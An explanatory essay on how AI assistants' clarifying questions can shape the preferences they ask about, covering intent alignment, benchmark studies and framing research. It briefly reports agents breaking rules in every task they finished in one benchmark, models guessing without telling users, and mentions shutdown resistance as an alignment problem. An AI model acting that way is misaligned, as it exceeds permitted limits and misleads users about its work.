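# How clarifying questions from AI assistants shape the intentions they ask about

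## What clarifying questions are supposed to find out

A clarifying question is one an AI assistant asks a user, before or during a task, to find out what the user wants. For example, a user might type "find us somewhere nice for dinner" to an assistant that can search restaurant listings and book a table. The request gives no date, price, number of people or kind of food, and "nice" might mean quiet, fashionable or good with small children. Researchers call this underspecification, meaning that the instruction leaves open something the user could settle if asked. The assistant can guess and book, or it can first ask, "What sort of food do you all like?"

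Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) observe that AI assistants increasingly ask clarifying questions. Their paper, *Is That Clear?*, reports an experiment on how people treat an assistant's advice after answering its questions. In one scenario, the user has to arrange a dinner for friends in Chicago, with everyone at one table, separate payments and a budget per head that covers booking fees. A request that states all three requirements still leaves the user's preferences open, and Zheng and colleagues wrote a question to draw out each preference.

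Asking a clarifying question seems like the obvious remedy for an unclear request. The stakes are low when the request is for a dinner booking, but one line of thought in AI safety relies heavily on the same remedy.

### The argument for asking

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the right aims. Value alignment means building a system that holds human values and acts on them. Intent alignment is a more modest goal, which is to build a system that tries to do what a particular person wants. In *Conflating value alignment and intent alignment is causing confusion*, the alignment researcher Seth Herd calls value alignment the better target and probably the harder one.

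In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024), Herd argues for the humbler goal of making artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad, roughly human abilities, follow instructions. He argues that nobody knows how to specify human values precisely and stably enough to install them in a machine. A system that follows instructions as the speaker meant them doesn't need that specification, because the speaker keeps the values and supplies the instructions. When the system is unsure what the speaker meant, it checks. Herd calls this "do what I mean and check" and compares it to how a good employee behaves. When preparing a report for the first time, such an employee repeats back which report the boss wants, which sources to use and when it is due. Even an employee who feels certain that the boss badly wants a holiday doesn't clear the boss's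 calendar without asking.

The argument is attractive when applied to the dinner. The assistant can ask the user and book based on the answer, without a theory of what makes a good evening or a view on how to weigh one guest's small budget against another's love of wine.

In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), Herd judged that instruction-following had become the main alignment target in practice, and that it was harder than he had first thought. He listed four problems: systems that resist shutdown, confusion over whose instructions count, too many people in command of powerful systems, and training that mixes instruction-following with other goals. None of these problems is about whether the person has a definite answer when the system checks with them.

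Joe Rogero argued in *Intent alignment seems incoherent* (2025) that any instruction in a natural language is ambiguous, so the system must either use its own judgment or ask. If it asks, the reply will be ambiguous too, and at some point the system has to stop asking and act. The person giving the instruction also has conflicting urges, and somebody has to settle the conflicts. Rogero concluded that intent alignment either turns into full value alignment or breaks down. Herd agreed about long-term intentions, which he said people mostly don't have, but explained that he meant short-term intent, or following intent only where it exists. Rogero answered that the same problem seemed to arise in the short term.

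The dinner example partly supports Rogero. A wish to eat on Saturday is about as short-term as an intent can be, yet the user may still have no view about the food. Herd's qualification is sensible, but it shifts the problem from whether the assistant is willing to ask to whether there is an intent to find.

### Intentions, preferences and unfinished plans

A preference ranks options, such as Thai food over pizza, while an intention is a commitment to do something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes an intention as more than the strongest desire of the moment, and credits the philosopher Michael Bratman, among others, with stressing this element of commitment. In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), Bratman observed that people sometimes settle on one of several conflicting options they find equally attractive. Someone who likes two restaurants equally can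 still decide on one, tell their companions and set off.

Most intentions are also incomplete. Bratman (1987), in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, treated them as elements of partial plans, which a person fills in over time. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), he wrote that such plans settle some practical questions about the future, pose problems about means, and filter the solutions. The user who wants dinner has decided to go out with these friends on Saturday. That raises the problem of where to go and rules out any place that closes at six or seats only two, but it doesn't select a restaurant. A gap in the instruction may therefore be a gap in the plan itself, since people ordinarily leave some decisions for later. When the assistant asks about such a gap, the user can answer by deciding something, and the assistant may then store that decision as if the user had reported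 a standing preference.

### When the user has an answer, has none, or has two

A user who receives a clarifying question may already have an answer that they left out of the instruction, may have no answer until asked, or may be prone to give conflicting answers to equivalent questions.

The simplest case is omission. The user knows that one of the friends can't eat shellfish but didn't mention it in the request. Asking "Any allergies?" brings out this fact, and so would a differently worded question. This is a latent preference or requirement, one the person already holds whether or not anyone has stated it.

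Good clarifying questions can recover many of the details a request leaves out. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) started from very detailed written descriptions of photographs. They hid between one and fifteen details of each description and turned the rest into a natural request for an image. A second language model played the user, with the full description and instructions to answer only what the assistant asked. The assistant then wrote its own description, and a third model counted how many hidden details it contained. Without any questions, the untrained assistant guessed 14.8% of them. With one question for each hidden detail, it recovered 27.7%, and after training on such conversations, 78.2%. The trained assistant guessed 13.6% without questions, about the same as before, so the improvement came from the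 conversation. In a further study, 76 people tried to get an image generator to reproduce a photograph in front of them. They came closer with the trained assistant, with fewer questions and in less time.

These results are strong for omitted answers, which are the only kind the design allows. The photograph shows whether there is a cat on the left, but there is no comparable record of whether the user would enjoy a tasting menu.

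People often don't have an answer to a clarifying question yet. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson, dislikes the formal draft, and suggests "maybe a unique tone?" When the assistant asks what type, the user doesn't know. The user comes to want a narrative that is both restrained and revealing only after seeing one draft that is too intimate and another that is too distant. In the dinner example, the equivalent is asking a user who has never eaten Georgian food how they feel about it.

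Kim and colleagues built simulated users who begin with a few vague wishes and can voice a more specific one only after the assistant has brought it up. They instructed two small language models to help these users discover what they wanted. Llama-3.1-8B mostly asked clarifying questions that the simulated users could not answer, and its score for wishes discovered in a drawing task fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. Qwen3-8B offered concrete options instead, and its score in creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. The failure of plain questions is partly an artefact of the simulation, whose rules forbid users to answer them.

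There is some evidence from people too. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) criticise the "expert-user assumption" that users can state their preferences in full when pressed. They asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater and put ten questions to each about things like price, neckline and material. Participants could answer at once or ask for examples or a technical explanation. None answered all ten questions directly. Participants went on to state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation. The sample was small and the purchase was imaginary. The researchers also counted any non-empty reply as a preference, so the figures can't show whether the examples reminded people of a preference they already had or gave them a new one.

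A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, partly from the way the assistant put the question. Kim and colleagues say that they model discovery, not construction, so their assistant can bring up only what the simulated user was already disposed to want. They add that real users may form intents entirely in the conversation, which gives the assistant more influence over the result. Saracay and colleagues do speak of construction, and they cite earlier social science for the view that people don't simply retrieve preferences from memory. Yet their formal model gives each user a target item from the start, and the features of that item fix every preference the user can come to have. The assistant affects which preferences the user becomes aware of, but not their content. Neither model, then, includes a user who would have ended up wanting something else if the assistant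 had asked differently. There is a good case for helping an undecided user with examples and explanations, but doing so is different from finding out what the user wants.

The remaining condition is conflict. Suppose two restaurants suit the party, a quiet one at $45 a head and a noisy one at $30. The assistant could ask, "Would you pay $15 more each for somewhere quiet?" or "Would you put up with some noise to save $15 each?" Both questions offer the same choice, but a user might well say yes to whichever one is asked, and so choose the quiet restaurant under the first wording and the noisy one under the second.

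Equivalent ways of asking should yield the same preference, a requirement that decision theorists call procedure invariance. Let *c*(*p*) be the option that a person chooses when the assistant asks in manner *p*. If *p* and *q* present the same options with the same consequences, then, exact ties aside, *c*(*p*) should equal *c*(*q*). A person whose preferences fail this test is incoherent in the sense used here. So is a person whose preferences conflict with one another, say by ranking Thai above Italian, Italian above steak, and steak above Thai. Calling someone incoherent in this sense is not an insult, since experiments on framing effects, in which people change their answers when the same options are described differently, have found such reversals in ordinary, attentive people.

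The exception for ties makes Bratman's point relevant again. A user who likes two restaurants equally can name one today and the other tomorrow without any conflict. An assistant that gets two different answers can't tell from them alone whether the user is torn or doesn't mind either way.

A plain question works only when the user has an answer and left it out. If the user has no answer, they may say "not sure" or make one up, which the assistant then treats as an existing intention. If the user has two conflicting answers, the wording of the question determines which one they give. A second question can reveal the conflict but doesn't resolve it. The assistant could then ask which answer the user really meant, but the wording of that question can also influence the reply.

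The reply "The quiet one, please" could come from a user who decided last week, one who decided just now, or one who would have said the opposite if the question had been worded differently, and its text doesn't show which. Developers also can't sort users into these types in advance, because the same user can have a firm answer about shellfish, no answer about Georgian food, and two different answers about noise and price, depending on the wording. In the sweater study, gender was the only feature that every participant treated in the same way.

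### How current assistants put their questions

In the Model Spec (2025), which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI tells the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". In a summary of the document, OpenAI describes a balance between avoiding steering users and working to understand their goals and clear up uncertain details. These two aims are harder to separate than that suggests, because a question meant to clear up a detail can also push the user toward a particular answer.

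In an ordinary chat, the assistant asks its question in a sentence and the user replies in free text. This works well when the user knows the answer but left it out of the request, as when the user with the allergic friend types "no shellfish". It gives little help to a user who has no answer in mind.

Many products now offer a short list of options. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, a guide for programmers who build applications on its Claude models, describes how Claude does this. When a task allows several valid approaches, Claude calls a tool that pauses the work and shows the user a multiple-choice question. In the guide's example, the question is how to format the output, and the options are "Summary", described as "Brief overview", and "Detailed", described as "Full explanation". Claude writes the question, labels and descriptions. The programmer's application displays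 them and can't add its own questions. Each call can include one to four questions, with two to four options each. Anthropic acknowledges that these options won't always cover what users want and advises programmers to add an "Other" choice that accepts free text. Whether users see that choice depends on the application. If the user picks a listed option, Claude receives its label, which doesn't show whether the user chose it confidently or reluctantly.

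Research systems use similar formats. Each question in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues had two options, each with a benefit and a drawback to make the trade-off plain. *IntentRL* (2026), which trains an assistant to question users before it starts a long research task, instructs the model to ask exactly one concise question with two or three answer choices, to avoid making things feel complicated. The instructions also forbid repeating a question. This spares users some irritation, but most people would consider a reworded version of the same question a repetition, so an assistant that obeys the rule will seldom collect the pair of answers that could reveal a conflict.

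## How an assistant decides whether to ask and what to ask

Most research on how an assistant decides whether to ask a clarifying question, and which one, treats the question as a measurement of the user's preference. A good question is one whose answer will probably narrow down what that preference could be. Statisticians use the same method, called Bayesian experimental design, to choose experiments.

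### The standard calculation

Let *θ* stand for the user's preference. In the dinner example, *θ* is either "quiet" (the restaurant at $45 a head) or "noisy" (the one at $30). The assistant starts with a prior, *P*(*θ*), which gives each possibility a probability. Suppose 70% of similar users prefer the quiet restaurant. The assistant also needs an answer model, *P*(*a* | *θ*, *q*), the probability that a user with preference *θ* gives answer *a* to question *q*. Suppose users name the restaurant they prefer 90% of the time and otherwise misread the question or hit the wrong button. Bayes' rule then turns an answer into a new set of probabilities:

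*P*(*θ* | *a*, *q*) = *P*(*a* | *θ*, *q*) × *P*(*θ*) / *P*(*a* | *q*)

The chance of hearing "quiet" is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. After that answer, the probability that the user prefers the quiet restaurant rises from 70% to 0.63/0.66, or about 95%. After the answer "noisy", the probability that the user prefers the noisy one is 0.27/0.34, or about 79%.

To compare questions, the assistant needs a single number for how uncertain it is. The usual measure is entropy, which is one bit when two options are equally likely and zero when one is certain. Here the entropy is 0.881 bits before the question, 0.267 after "quiet" and 0.734 after "noisy". The average of the last two, weighted by how likely each answer is, is 0.425 bits. The expected information gain is the drop from 0.881 to 0.425, or 0.456 bits. The assistant can do the same calculation for every question it might ask and pick the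 one with the highest gain. If both restaurants have parking, a question about parking has an expected gain of zero.

Whether a question is worth asking depends on how much the answer would improve the assistant's choice, which information gain doesn't measure. If the right restaurant is worth 10 points to the user and the wrong one nothing, an assistant that books the quiet place without asking can expect 7 points, and one that asks and follows the answer can expect 9. It should therefore ask if the interruption takes away less than 2 points. If instead 96% of users prefer the quiet restaurant, the question still yields about 0.09 bits. But even if the user answers "noisy", the calculated chance that they prefer the quiet one is 73%, so the assistant would book it whatever the answer and has no reason to ask.

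The model in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) penalizes an assistant for notifying the person, for the time the person spends answering, and for every period in which the task stays unfinished. The assistant can also search existing records for the answer, which carries its own penalty. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the user's old emails contain the missing detail, and that each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search succeeds with probability 25%. If it fails, the second succeeds with probability 17%, and if that fails too, the third succeeds with probability 10%. After enough failures, asking becomes better than searching again. An assistant with other work to do may do better to ask earlier, because it can keep working while it waits. The model assumes that every answer is correct, which lets the paper study timing separately from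 reliability.

### What the calculation leaves out

The question *q* appears in the answer model but not in the prior. In full, Bayes' rule would use *P*(*θ* | *q*), the probability of each preference once the assistant has asked the question. The standard calculation uses *P*(*θ*) instead, which assumes that the question doesn't affect what the user prefers. That assumption is reasonable for the friend who can't eat shellfish. The assistant can still allow for questions that confuse people or lead them to misreport, but it treats every bad answer as an inaccurate report of a preference the user already had.

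Choosing questions by expected information gain works badly for a user who has no preference. Suppose the user picks whichever of two restaurants is listed first 80% of the time. The assistant starts by treating the two as equally likely to be the user's preference, and it assumes that the answer reveals which one is. If it lists the quiet restaurant first and the user picks it, the assistant's entropy about the preference falls from one bit to zero, even though the user has no preference.

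If the assistant asks again with the order swapped, the user reverses the answer in 68% of cases. Assuming the two choices are independent, this is the chance that the user picks the first-listed option both times (0.8² = 0.64) or the second-listed option both times (0.2² = 0.04). Repeating the question in the original order doesn't reveal the effect of order, because the two answers also agree in 68% of cases and the agreement looks like confirmation.

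An assistant can account for users who don't care by including "no preference" among the possibilities it considers. Suppose "quiet", "noisy" and "no preference" start out equally likely, and the assistant knows that users with no preference pick the top option 80% of the time. If a user picks the quiet restaurant, the chance that they have no preference is 44% if it was at the top of the list and 17% if it was at the bottom. Simply allowing for errors helps little, because an assistant that expects 10% of answers to be slips will still end up 90% sure of the preference. But to use the better method, the assistant has to know how strong the habit of picking the top option is, and few developers will have measured it for their own product.

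Even the repaired version treats "no preference" as a fixed fact about the user. Someone who has just said "the quiet one" may start looking forward to a quiet evening, and the record is then accurate partly because the question was asked. The usual formula can also count this influence as learning. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the gain as the entropy of the user's goal before the question minus its entropy after the question and answer. If a question were so persuasive that everyone who read it came to want the quiet restaurant, the entropy would fall from one bit to zero. The formula would score the question at a full bit, although the assistant could have predicted the answer and learned nothing from it. This can't happen in Deng and colleagues' system, because their benchmark fixes the user's goal before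 the conversation starts.

### How training builds the assumption in

An assistant that converses freely can't do the calculation exactly, since it would have to consider every goal a user might have and every reply they might give. Developers instead train a language model to ask questions that score well on a substitute measure. Deng and colleagues reward a question by how much the question and the user's reply raise the probability that the model itself assigns to the text of the true goal. Not asking earns zero. A second language model simulates the user. When it revealed the goal in reply to vague questions, the assistant could earn the reward without learning to ask good ones, so the simulated user has to be strict about what it reveals. On simulated customer-service tasks, the trained questioner raised the success rate by 3.7% on average and added only 0.3 steps per task.

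*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) presents CIGAsk, a training method that uses a similar reward. Each training item has an ambiguous or clear query, the user's true intent and the correct answer. After the assistant asks a question and a simulated user replies, a frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the reply. The reward is the natural logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, multiplied by 0.3. If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the ratio is 4 and the reward is about 0.42.

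In one case, the user asks for an "operating loss carryforward" from a table that covers two years. When the assistant asks "Could you provide more context?", the user only restates the query, and the assistant gives a wrong figure. When it instead asks "Which period are you asking about?", the user gives the date and the assistant answers correctly.

This reward teaches the model what to ask. To teach it when to ask, CIGAsk adds 0.3 if the assistant asks about a query that the dataset labels ambiguous. It subtracts 0.3 if the assistant fails to ask about an ambiguous query or asks about a clear one. After training, a model with seven billion parameters asked about 87% of the ambiguous queries in a set of financial questions and 26% of the clear ones. Without the bonus, it asked about only 17% of the ambiguous ones. The method works well for recovering a missing year from a table.

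*Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), a Google paper by Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, applies the same idea to taste in films. A language model first wrote profiles of viewers from their past ratings. Another model ranked the entries in each profile from general to specific and wrote a question for each one. It then deleted the entries one at a time, starting with the most specific, until the profile was empty. Each deletion produced a training example that paired the remaining profile with the question that would restore the deleted entry. A small model trained on these pairs learned to start from an empty profile and ask about genre early, directors later, and humour or special effects towards the end. With up to ten questions per viewer, training raised the overlap between the rebuilt profile and the original from 0.40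 to 0.68 on a standard measure of shared wording.

In the profile-deletion method, a model wrote each question from its answer, so every training question has a right answer. When the assistant asks about something the profile doesn't cover, the simulated viewer finds no answer and the system records "No Preference". *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), a test of how models handle ambiguity, similarly instructs its simulated user to reply "I have no preferences. Please proceed with your best judgement" when the user's listed preferences don't cover the question.

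Real users with no preference don't always say so, and some pick the first option on the list. The simulated users in these two systems never do that, so an assistant trained or tested on them never encounters the case where the calculation goes wrong. Some other simulated users are different, such as those in CoPref, who form preferences as the conversation goes on. Li, Wu and Meng acknowledge that their training assumes a cooperative user who answers accurately, and that they haven't tested the method on noisier or human replies.

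People also leave out more than simulated users do, even when they know the answer. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) had 19 participants play an operator who knew facts that an AI planner needed. After the planner submitted a wrong plan, 43% of the participants' replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated operator.

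None of this shows that trained assistants push users towards particular answers. An assistant whose reward is tied to a fixed target gains nothing by trying to change that target. But because the target can't change in these tests, a high score isn't evidence that the assistant doesn't change a real user's preferences.

### How often current models ask

Models seldom ask clarifying questions without special training. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, more than half of them ambiguous. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified the ambiguous ones fairly well, often 60–80% of the time. When simply given the questions, they nearly always answered, and even the models that asked most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made clarifying questions even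 rarer. Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards answers that human raters find helpful, so models learn not to express uncertainty. The models tested were from the GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 generation, which is now old.

Newer models ask somewhat more often, depending on what is missing from the request. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from research requests and gave them to three systems that search the web and write long reports. GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13–18% of runs when the scope, technical terms and user's preferences were all missing, and in 0–2% when only the preferences were missing. The other two systems almost never asked. When the systems didn't ask, they usually showed no sign of noticing the gap; otherwise, they stated an assumption and carried on. The less complete the request, the more the systems generally drew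 their search terms from their training instead of the user's words.

GPT-5.4 hardly ever asked when only the user's preferences were missing, although only the user can supply them. This is partly reasonable, since removing preferences usually lowered the quality scores only slightly, at least on benchmarks that score reports against fixed criteria. But removing the scope lowered the scores more, and GPT-5.4 asked about that just as rarely, in 0–2% of runs.

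*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested a more obvious gap by removing the person or thing being asked about from factual questions. Five open-weight models asked for clarification about a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and their wording didn't show the user that they were guessing.

Whether an assistant asks also depends on the software around the model. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, in four harnesses, the programs that supply a model with context and run its tools. On tasks with something missing or unclear, the models asked in an average of 8.5–10.7% of runs in three harnesses and 26.6% in the fourth. The choice of harness made more difference than the choice of model. When the missing information was a restriction on what the agent could do, agents finished 77.5% of the tasks and broke a rule in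 every one they finished. Huang and colleagues estimated that full answers to the few questions the agents asked would have raised the success rate only from zero to about 3%.

A correct result doesn't show that the assistant found out what the user meant. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tests agents that operate websites on a user's behalf, and it reviews 78 runs in which an agent ended up with the right item after an ambiguous request. In 69 of them, the agent chose while at least two readings of the request still pointed to different items. Only three agents had first received an answer that settled which reading the user meant.

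### What models ask about

When models do ask questions, they often miss the facts that matter. In the planning tasks that Tang and colleagues designed, a program measures how much each hidden fact matters. It looks for a single plan that does as well as possible whether or not the fact holds, then measures how far that plan can still fall short. If the shortfall is zero, the agent doesn't need to ask. In a task with two vehicles, one vehicle's 10:00 deadline for returning to the depot changes the best plan, but the other's 10:40 deadline doesn't. Four leading models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that changed the plan and 32–41% of the similar-sounding facts that didn't. Their first plans were unworkable on 58–98% of tasks when the request left out the hidden facts, and on 5–28% when it included them.

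Forcing an assistant to ask more questions helps only up to a point. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a study of database requests, found that instructing an agent to ask before answering recovered a good deal of lost accuracy. When the agent had to ask ten questions, an average of 4.8 matched real ambiguities, 2.9 concerned things that made no difference, and 1.8 were questions the user couldn't answer.

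*Asking but Missing* (2026), another study of data requests, classified the questions that models asked. Between 69% and 78% were about preferences, and the researchers conclude that most questions serve to confirm or correct an assumption the model has already made. If so, many users who get a question are reacting to the assistant's guess.

Many gaps in a task aren't about the user at all. In the dinner example, only the user can say whether a quiet room is worth $15 more, but the assistant can check for itself whether the restaurant has a table on Saturday. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, built a system called PROUR to tell these cases apart. It generates several interpretations of what the user wants and estimates, under each one, how likely the assistant is to take each possible next action. Its uncertainty about the action then splits into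 two parts:

total uncertainty = disagreement between interpretations + average uncertainty within each interpretation

Suppose PROUR considers two interpretations of "somewhere nice". If one clearly calls for booking the quiet restaurant and the other for the noisy one, all the uncertainty, one bit, comes from their disagreement, so PROUR asks the user. If both call for the quiet restaurant but the assistant can't tell whether it has a free table, the disagreement is zero and the uncertainty is within each interpretation, so PROUR checks the booking system. When both kinds of uncertainty are small, it acts. It first addresses uncertainty about what the user wants, because that can affect what is worth checking.

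In 19,022 steps from simulated retail and airline service, Li, Zhang and colleagues traced 89.1% of the missing information to the outside world and 10.9% to the user. The proportions would probably differ for a task like planning a holiday, where more depends on taste. PROUR completed 28.2% of the tasks, about 4.6 percentage points more than the best earlier method, and took fewer steps.

This sorting keeps the assistant from asking users about ticket numbers it could look up. But PROUR measures how much its guesses about the user disagree, and those guesses can disagree as much about a user who has no preference as about one who has a firm preference but didn't mention it. PROUR would question both users. Its training also rewards questions that bring it closer to a goal the benchmark has already fixed.

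### What happens when the assistant doesn't ask

An assistant that books somewhere without asking has to guess what the user left unsaid. It picks the most likely option, which is usually what most people want. In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan work out who gains and who loses when an assistant guesses this way.

In their model, the user has *n* yes-or-no preferences, such as whether they want a view, live music or a set menu. Users fall into two groups with opposite tastes, and a share *α* of them belong to the first group. Each user also departs from the group's taste on any given feature with probability *p*, which is less than one half. The assistant knows these proportions but not which group the user belongs to. It asks about *k* features, guesses the rest, and gets *B* of them wrong. The user's utility is

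*U* = *n* − *k* − *B*

Asking about a feature ensures that the assistant gets it right, but the burden on the user exactly equals the value of a correct feature. Asking is therefore worthwhile only if the answer also helps the assistant guess the other features.

With ten features and two groups of equal size, an assistant that asks no questions gets half the features right on average, for a utility of 5. If it asks one question, it guesses that the other nine features follow the same pattern as the answer. When users depart from their group's taste 10% of the time, each guess is right with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and the expected utility is 9 × 0.82 = 7.38. When they depart from it 40% of the time, the expected utility falls to 4.68, so it is better not to ask. The two options are equally good when users depart from their group's taste one third of the time.

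The result changes when one group is much larger. If 90% of users belong to the majority and *p* is 10%, an assistant that always guesses the majority taste without asking achieves an average utility of 8.2, while asking one question lowers the average to 7.38. But guessing gets nine of ten features right for a typical majority user and only one for a typical minority user. Park and colleagues point out that the policy that is best on average systematically disadvantages minority users.

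A designer who cares about this can give more weight to the users who do worst. Park and colleagues do so with a standard measure of welfare, the average of *U*^(1−*γ*) divided by 1 − *γ*. When *γ* is zero, this is ordinary average utility, and as *γ* rises, the worst-off users count for more. In their model, the best number of questions can rise with *γ* at first and then fall back to zero, because asking about all *n* features takes every user as much effort as the result is worth, which leaves them all with a utility of zero.

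When each question lowers utility only a little, asking more does reduce the inequality. Park and colleagues used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, counted each person's top two as liked, and subtracted 0.3 of the value of a correct guess for each question. Four questions gave the highest average utility but left a large gap between users with common and uncommon tastes. At *γ* = 5 the best number was nine, and at *γ* = 10 it was all ten, which gives every user a utility of 7.

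This is a good argument for asking people with unusual tastes, provided they know what their tastes are. The model assumes that every answer is true and that the feature then matches what the user wants. One of its examples is a traveller who doesn't yet know what type of visitor she is in an unfamiliar city. If she answers at random, the model still counts each feature she was asked about as a success.

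When an assistant doesn't ask, it makes the choice itself, and the user may never learn that there was one. *EA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI assistants working from imperfect instructions, describes a shopping task for a camping trip. A friend, Sam, had conditionally promised to bring some sleeping pads, so the number to buy depended on whether to count on that promise. GPT-5.5 decided not to and ordered four pads without asking, but it mentioned this decision in its reply, which at least gave the user a chance to object. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) notes that interrupting users to clarify a task usefully prompts them to consider options they might have missed, but becomes a burden when there are many assumptions to check.

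When users have no preference between the two restaurants, an assistant can influence where they eat more by not asking than by asking with the options in a biased order. If it always books the quiet one without asking, all of these users eat there. If it asks and lists the quiet one first, 80% do. If it shuffles the order, half do, which removes the overall bias, but the assistant still records a preference for each of them.

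## How the wording of a question helps produce the answer

The usual way of choosing clarifying questions assumes that a user's preference stays the same however the assistant asks about it. Psychologists have tested this assumption since about 1970 by presenting the same choice to people in different ways. Most of their participants were students filling in questionnaires, and many of the choices were about bets or shopping. But every time an assistant writes a question, it also has to decide on details these researchers varied, such as how to describe an option and which other options to list.

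### Describing the same options differently

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group of 155 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

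Each student saw only one wording, so no student gave contradictory answers. But 72% preferred certainty under one version and 78% preferred the gamble under the other. If the two groups were alike, at least half of these students would have chosen differently with the other wording.

Tversky and Kahneman explain the switch with prospect theory, in which people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life saved or lost counts for a little less than the one before. Suppose that the perceived size of a gain or loss grows with the square root of the number of lives. Saving 200 people is then worth 14.1, while a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth a third of 24.5, or 8.2, so the certain option looks better. Losing 400 people has a value of −20.0, while a two-thirds chance of losing 600 has a value of −16.3, so the gamble looks better. "Will be saved" encourages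 readers to use everyone dying as the reference point, while "will die" encourages them to use everyone living. Similarly, the reference point is the noisy restaurant in "pay $15 more for somewhere quiet" and the quiet one in "save $15 by putting up with some noise."

The effect is real, though probably smaller than it first looked. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014) repeated the experiment in a project with more than 6,000 participants and found an effect about half the original size. Researchers have since found framing effects in conversations with chatbots too.

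A harder objection is that the two wordings may not be equivalent. In *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, Weber and Johnson discuss work by Craig McKenzie and colleagues suggesting that logically equal descriptions can convey different information. A speaker who calls a glass half empty often implies that it used to be full. A user who reads "Would you put up with some noise?" might likewise think the assistant is warning them about the noise. That inference is reasonable when a person asks the question, because people usually have some reason for their phrasing. But the assistant may have had no reason for its phrasing, in which case a sensible user has changed their answer because of an accident of wording.

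### Choosing and naming a price

People can also contradict themselves when asked to choose between options and to price each one. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) designed pairs of bets that paid about the same on average. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average payoff of $3.95. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average payoff of $3.94. The researchers asked 173 students which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, the students imagined that they owned each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

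Of the 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet, although someone who prefers the safe bet should want more money for it. Students made this kind of reversal after 83% of their choices of the safe bet, but made the opposite kind after only 6% of their choices of the long shot. Carelessness would have produced more reversals of both kinds. The students were not indifferent between the bets either, since they had rated their preferences as equally strong whether or not they later reversed them.

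Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually not far enough. Choosing between two bets offers no such starting point. In a second experiment with 49 pairs of bets, a bigger prize raised the price people put on the long shot but didn't affect how often they chose it, while the size of the possible losses affected choices but not prices. This experiment asked for the most people would pay to play each bet, instead of the least they would sell it for, and that change brought prices for long shots much closer to the average payoff. Reversals of the expected kind fell to 51% of safe-bet choices, and the opposite kind rose to 27%.

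To see whether people would be more careful with real money, the researchers had 14 students, tested one at a time, choose between the bets and price them three times. They reminded the students of their earlier answers, urged them to reconsider, and then played the bets on a roulette wheel. The students still reversed 56% of their safe-bet choices, compared with 11% in the other direction. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

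One student interviewed after the roulette experiment had chosen the safe bet over the long shot all three times, yet had priced the safe bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. When Lichtenstein and Slovic asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and choices, he said "Yeah." If the last prices were what the bets were worth to him, a trader could buy the safe bet from him for 400 points, sell him the long shot for 550, and then give him back the safe bet, which he prefers, in exchange for the long shot. He would have the same bet he started with and 150 fewer points.

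To learn how much a user cares about quiet, an assistant can ask which of two restaurants they prefer or how much extra they would pay for a quiet one. The second question looks more informative because the answer is a number the assistant can apply to other restaurants. But it may also make the user think more about money than they would when choosing a place to eat, and the assistant would then give price too much weight in every later booking.

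### Which options are on the list

Suppose the assistant adds a third restaurant, at $90 a head, to the quiet one at $45 and the noisy one at $30. A user who knows what they want may pick the new one, but adding it shouldn't change which of the other two they prefer.

Simonson and Tversky, in *Choice in Context*, tested how an added option changes people's choices, using cameras from a shop catalogue. When 106 people chose between a $170 Minolta and a $240 one, they split evenly. Another 115 people could also choose a $470 model, and 22% chose the cheapest, 57% the middle one and 21% the most expensive. Among those in the second group who chose one of the original two cameras, 72% took the $240 model, up from 50% in the first group. The new camera drew its buyers mainly from the cheapest model, although one would expect it to draw them mainly from the next most expensive. Simonson and Tversky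 explain this as extremeness aversion, in which people weigh disadvantages more heavily than advantages and so favour a middle option, which has only small disadvantages compared with its neighbours.

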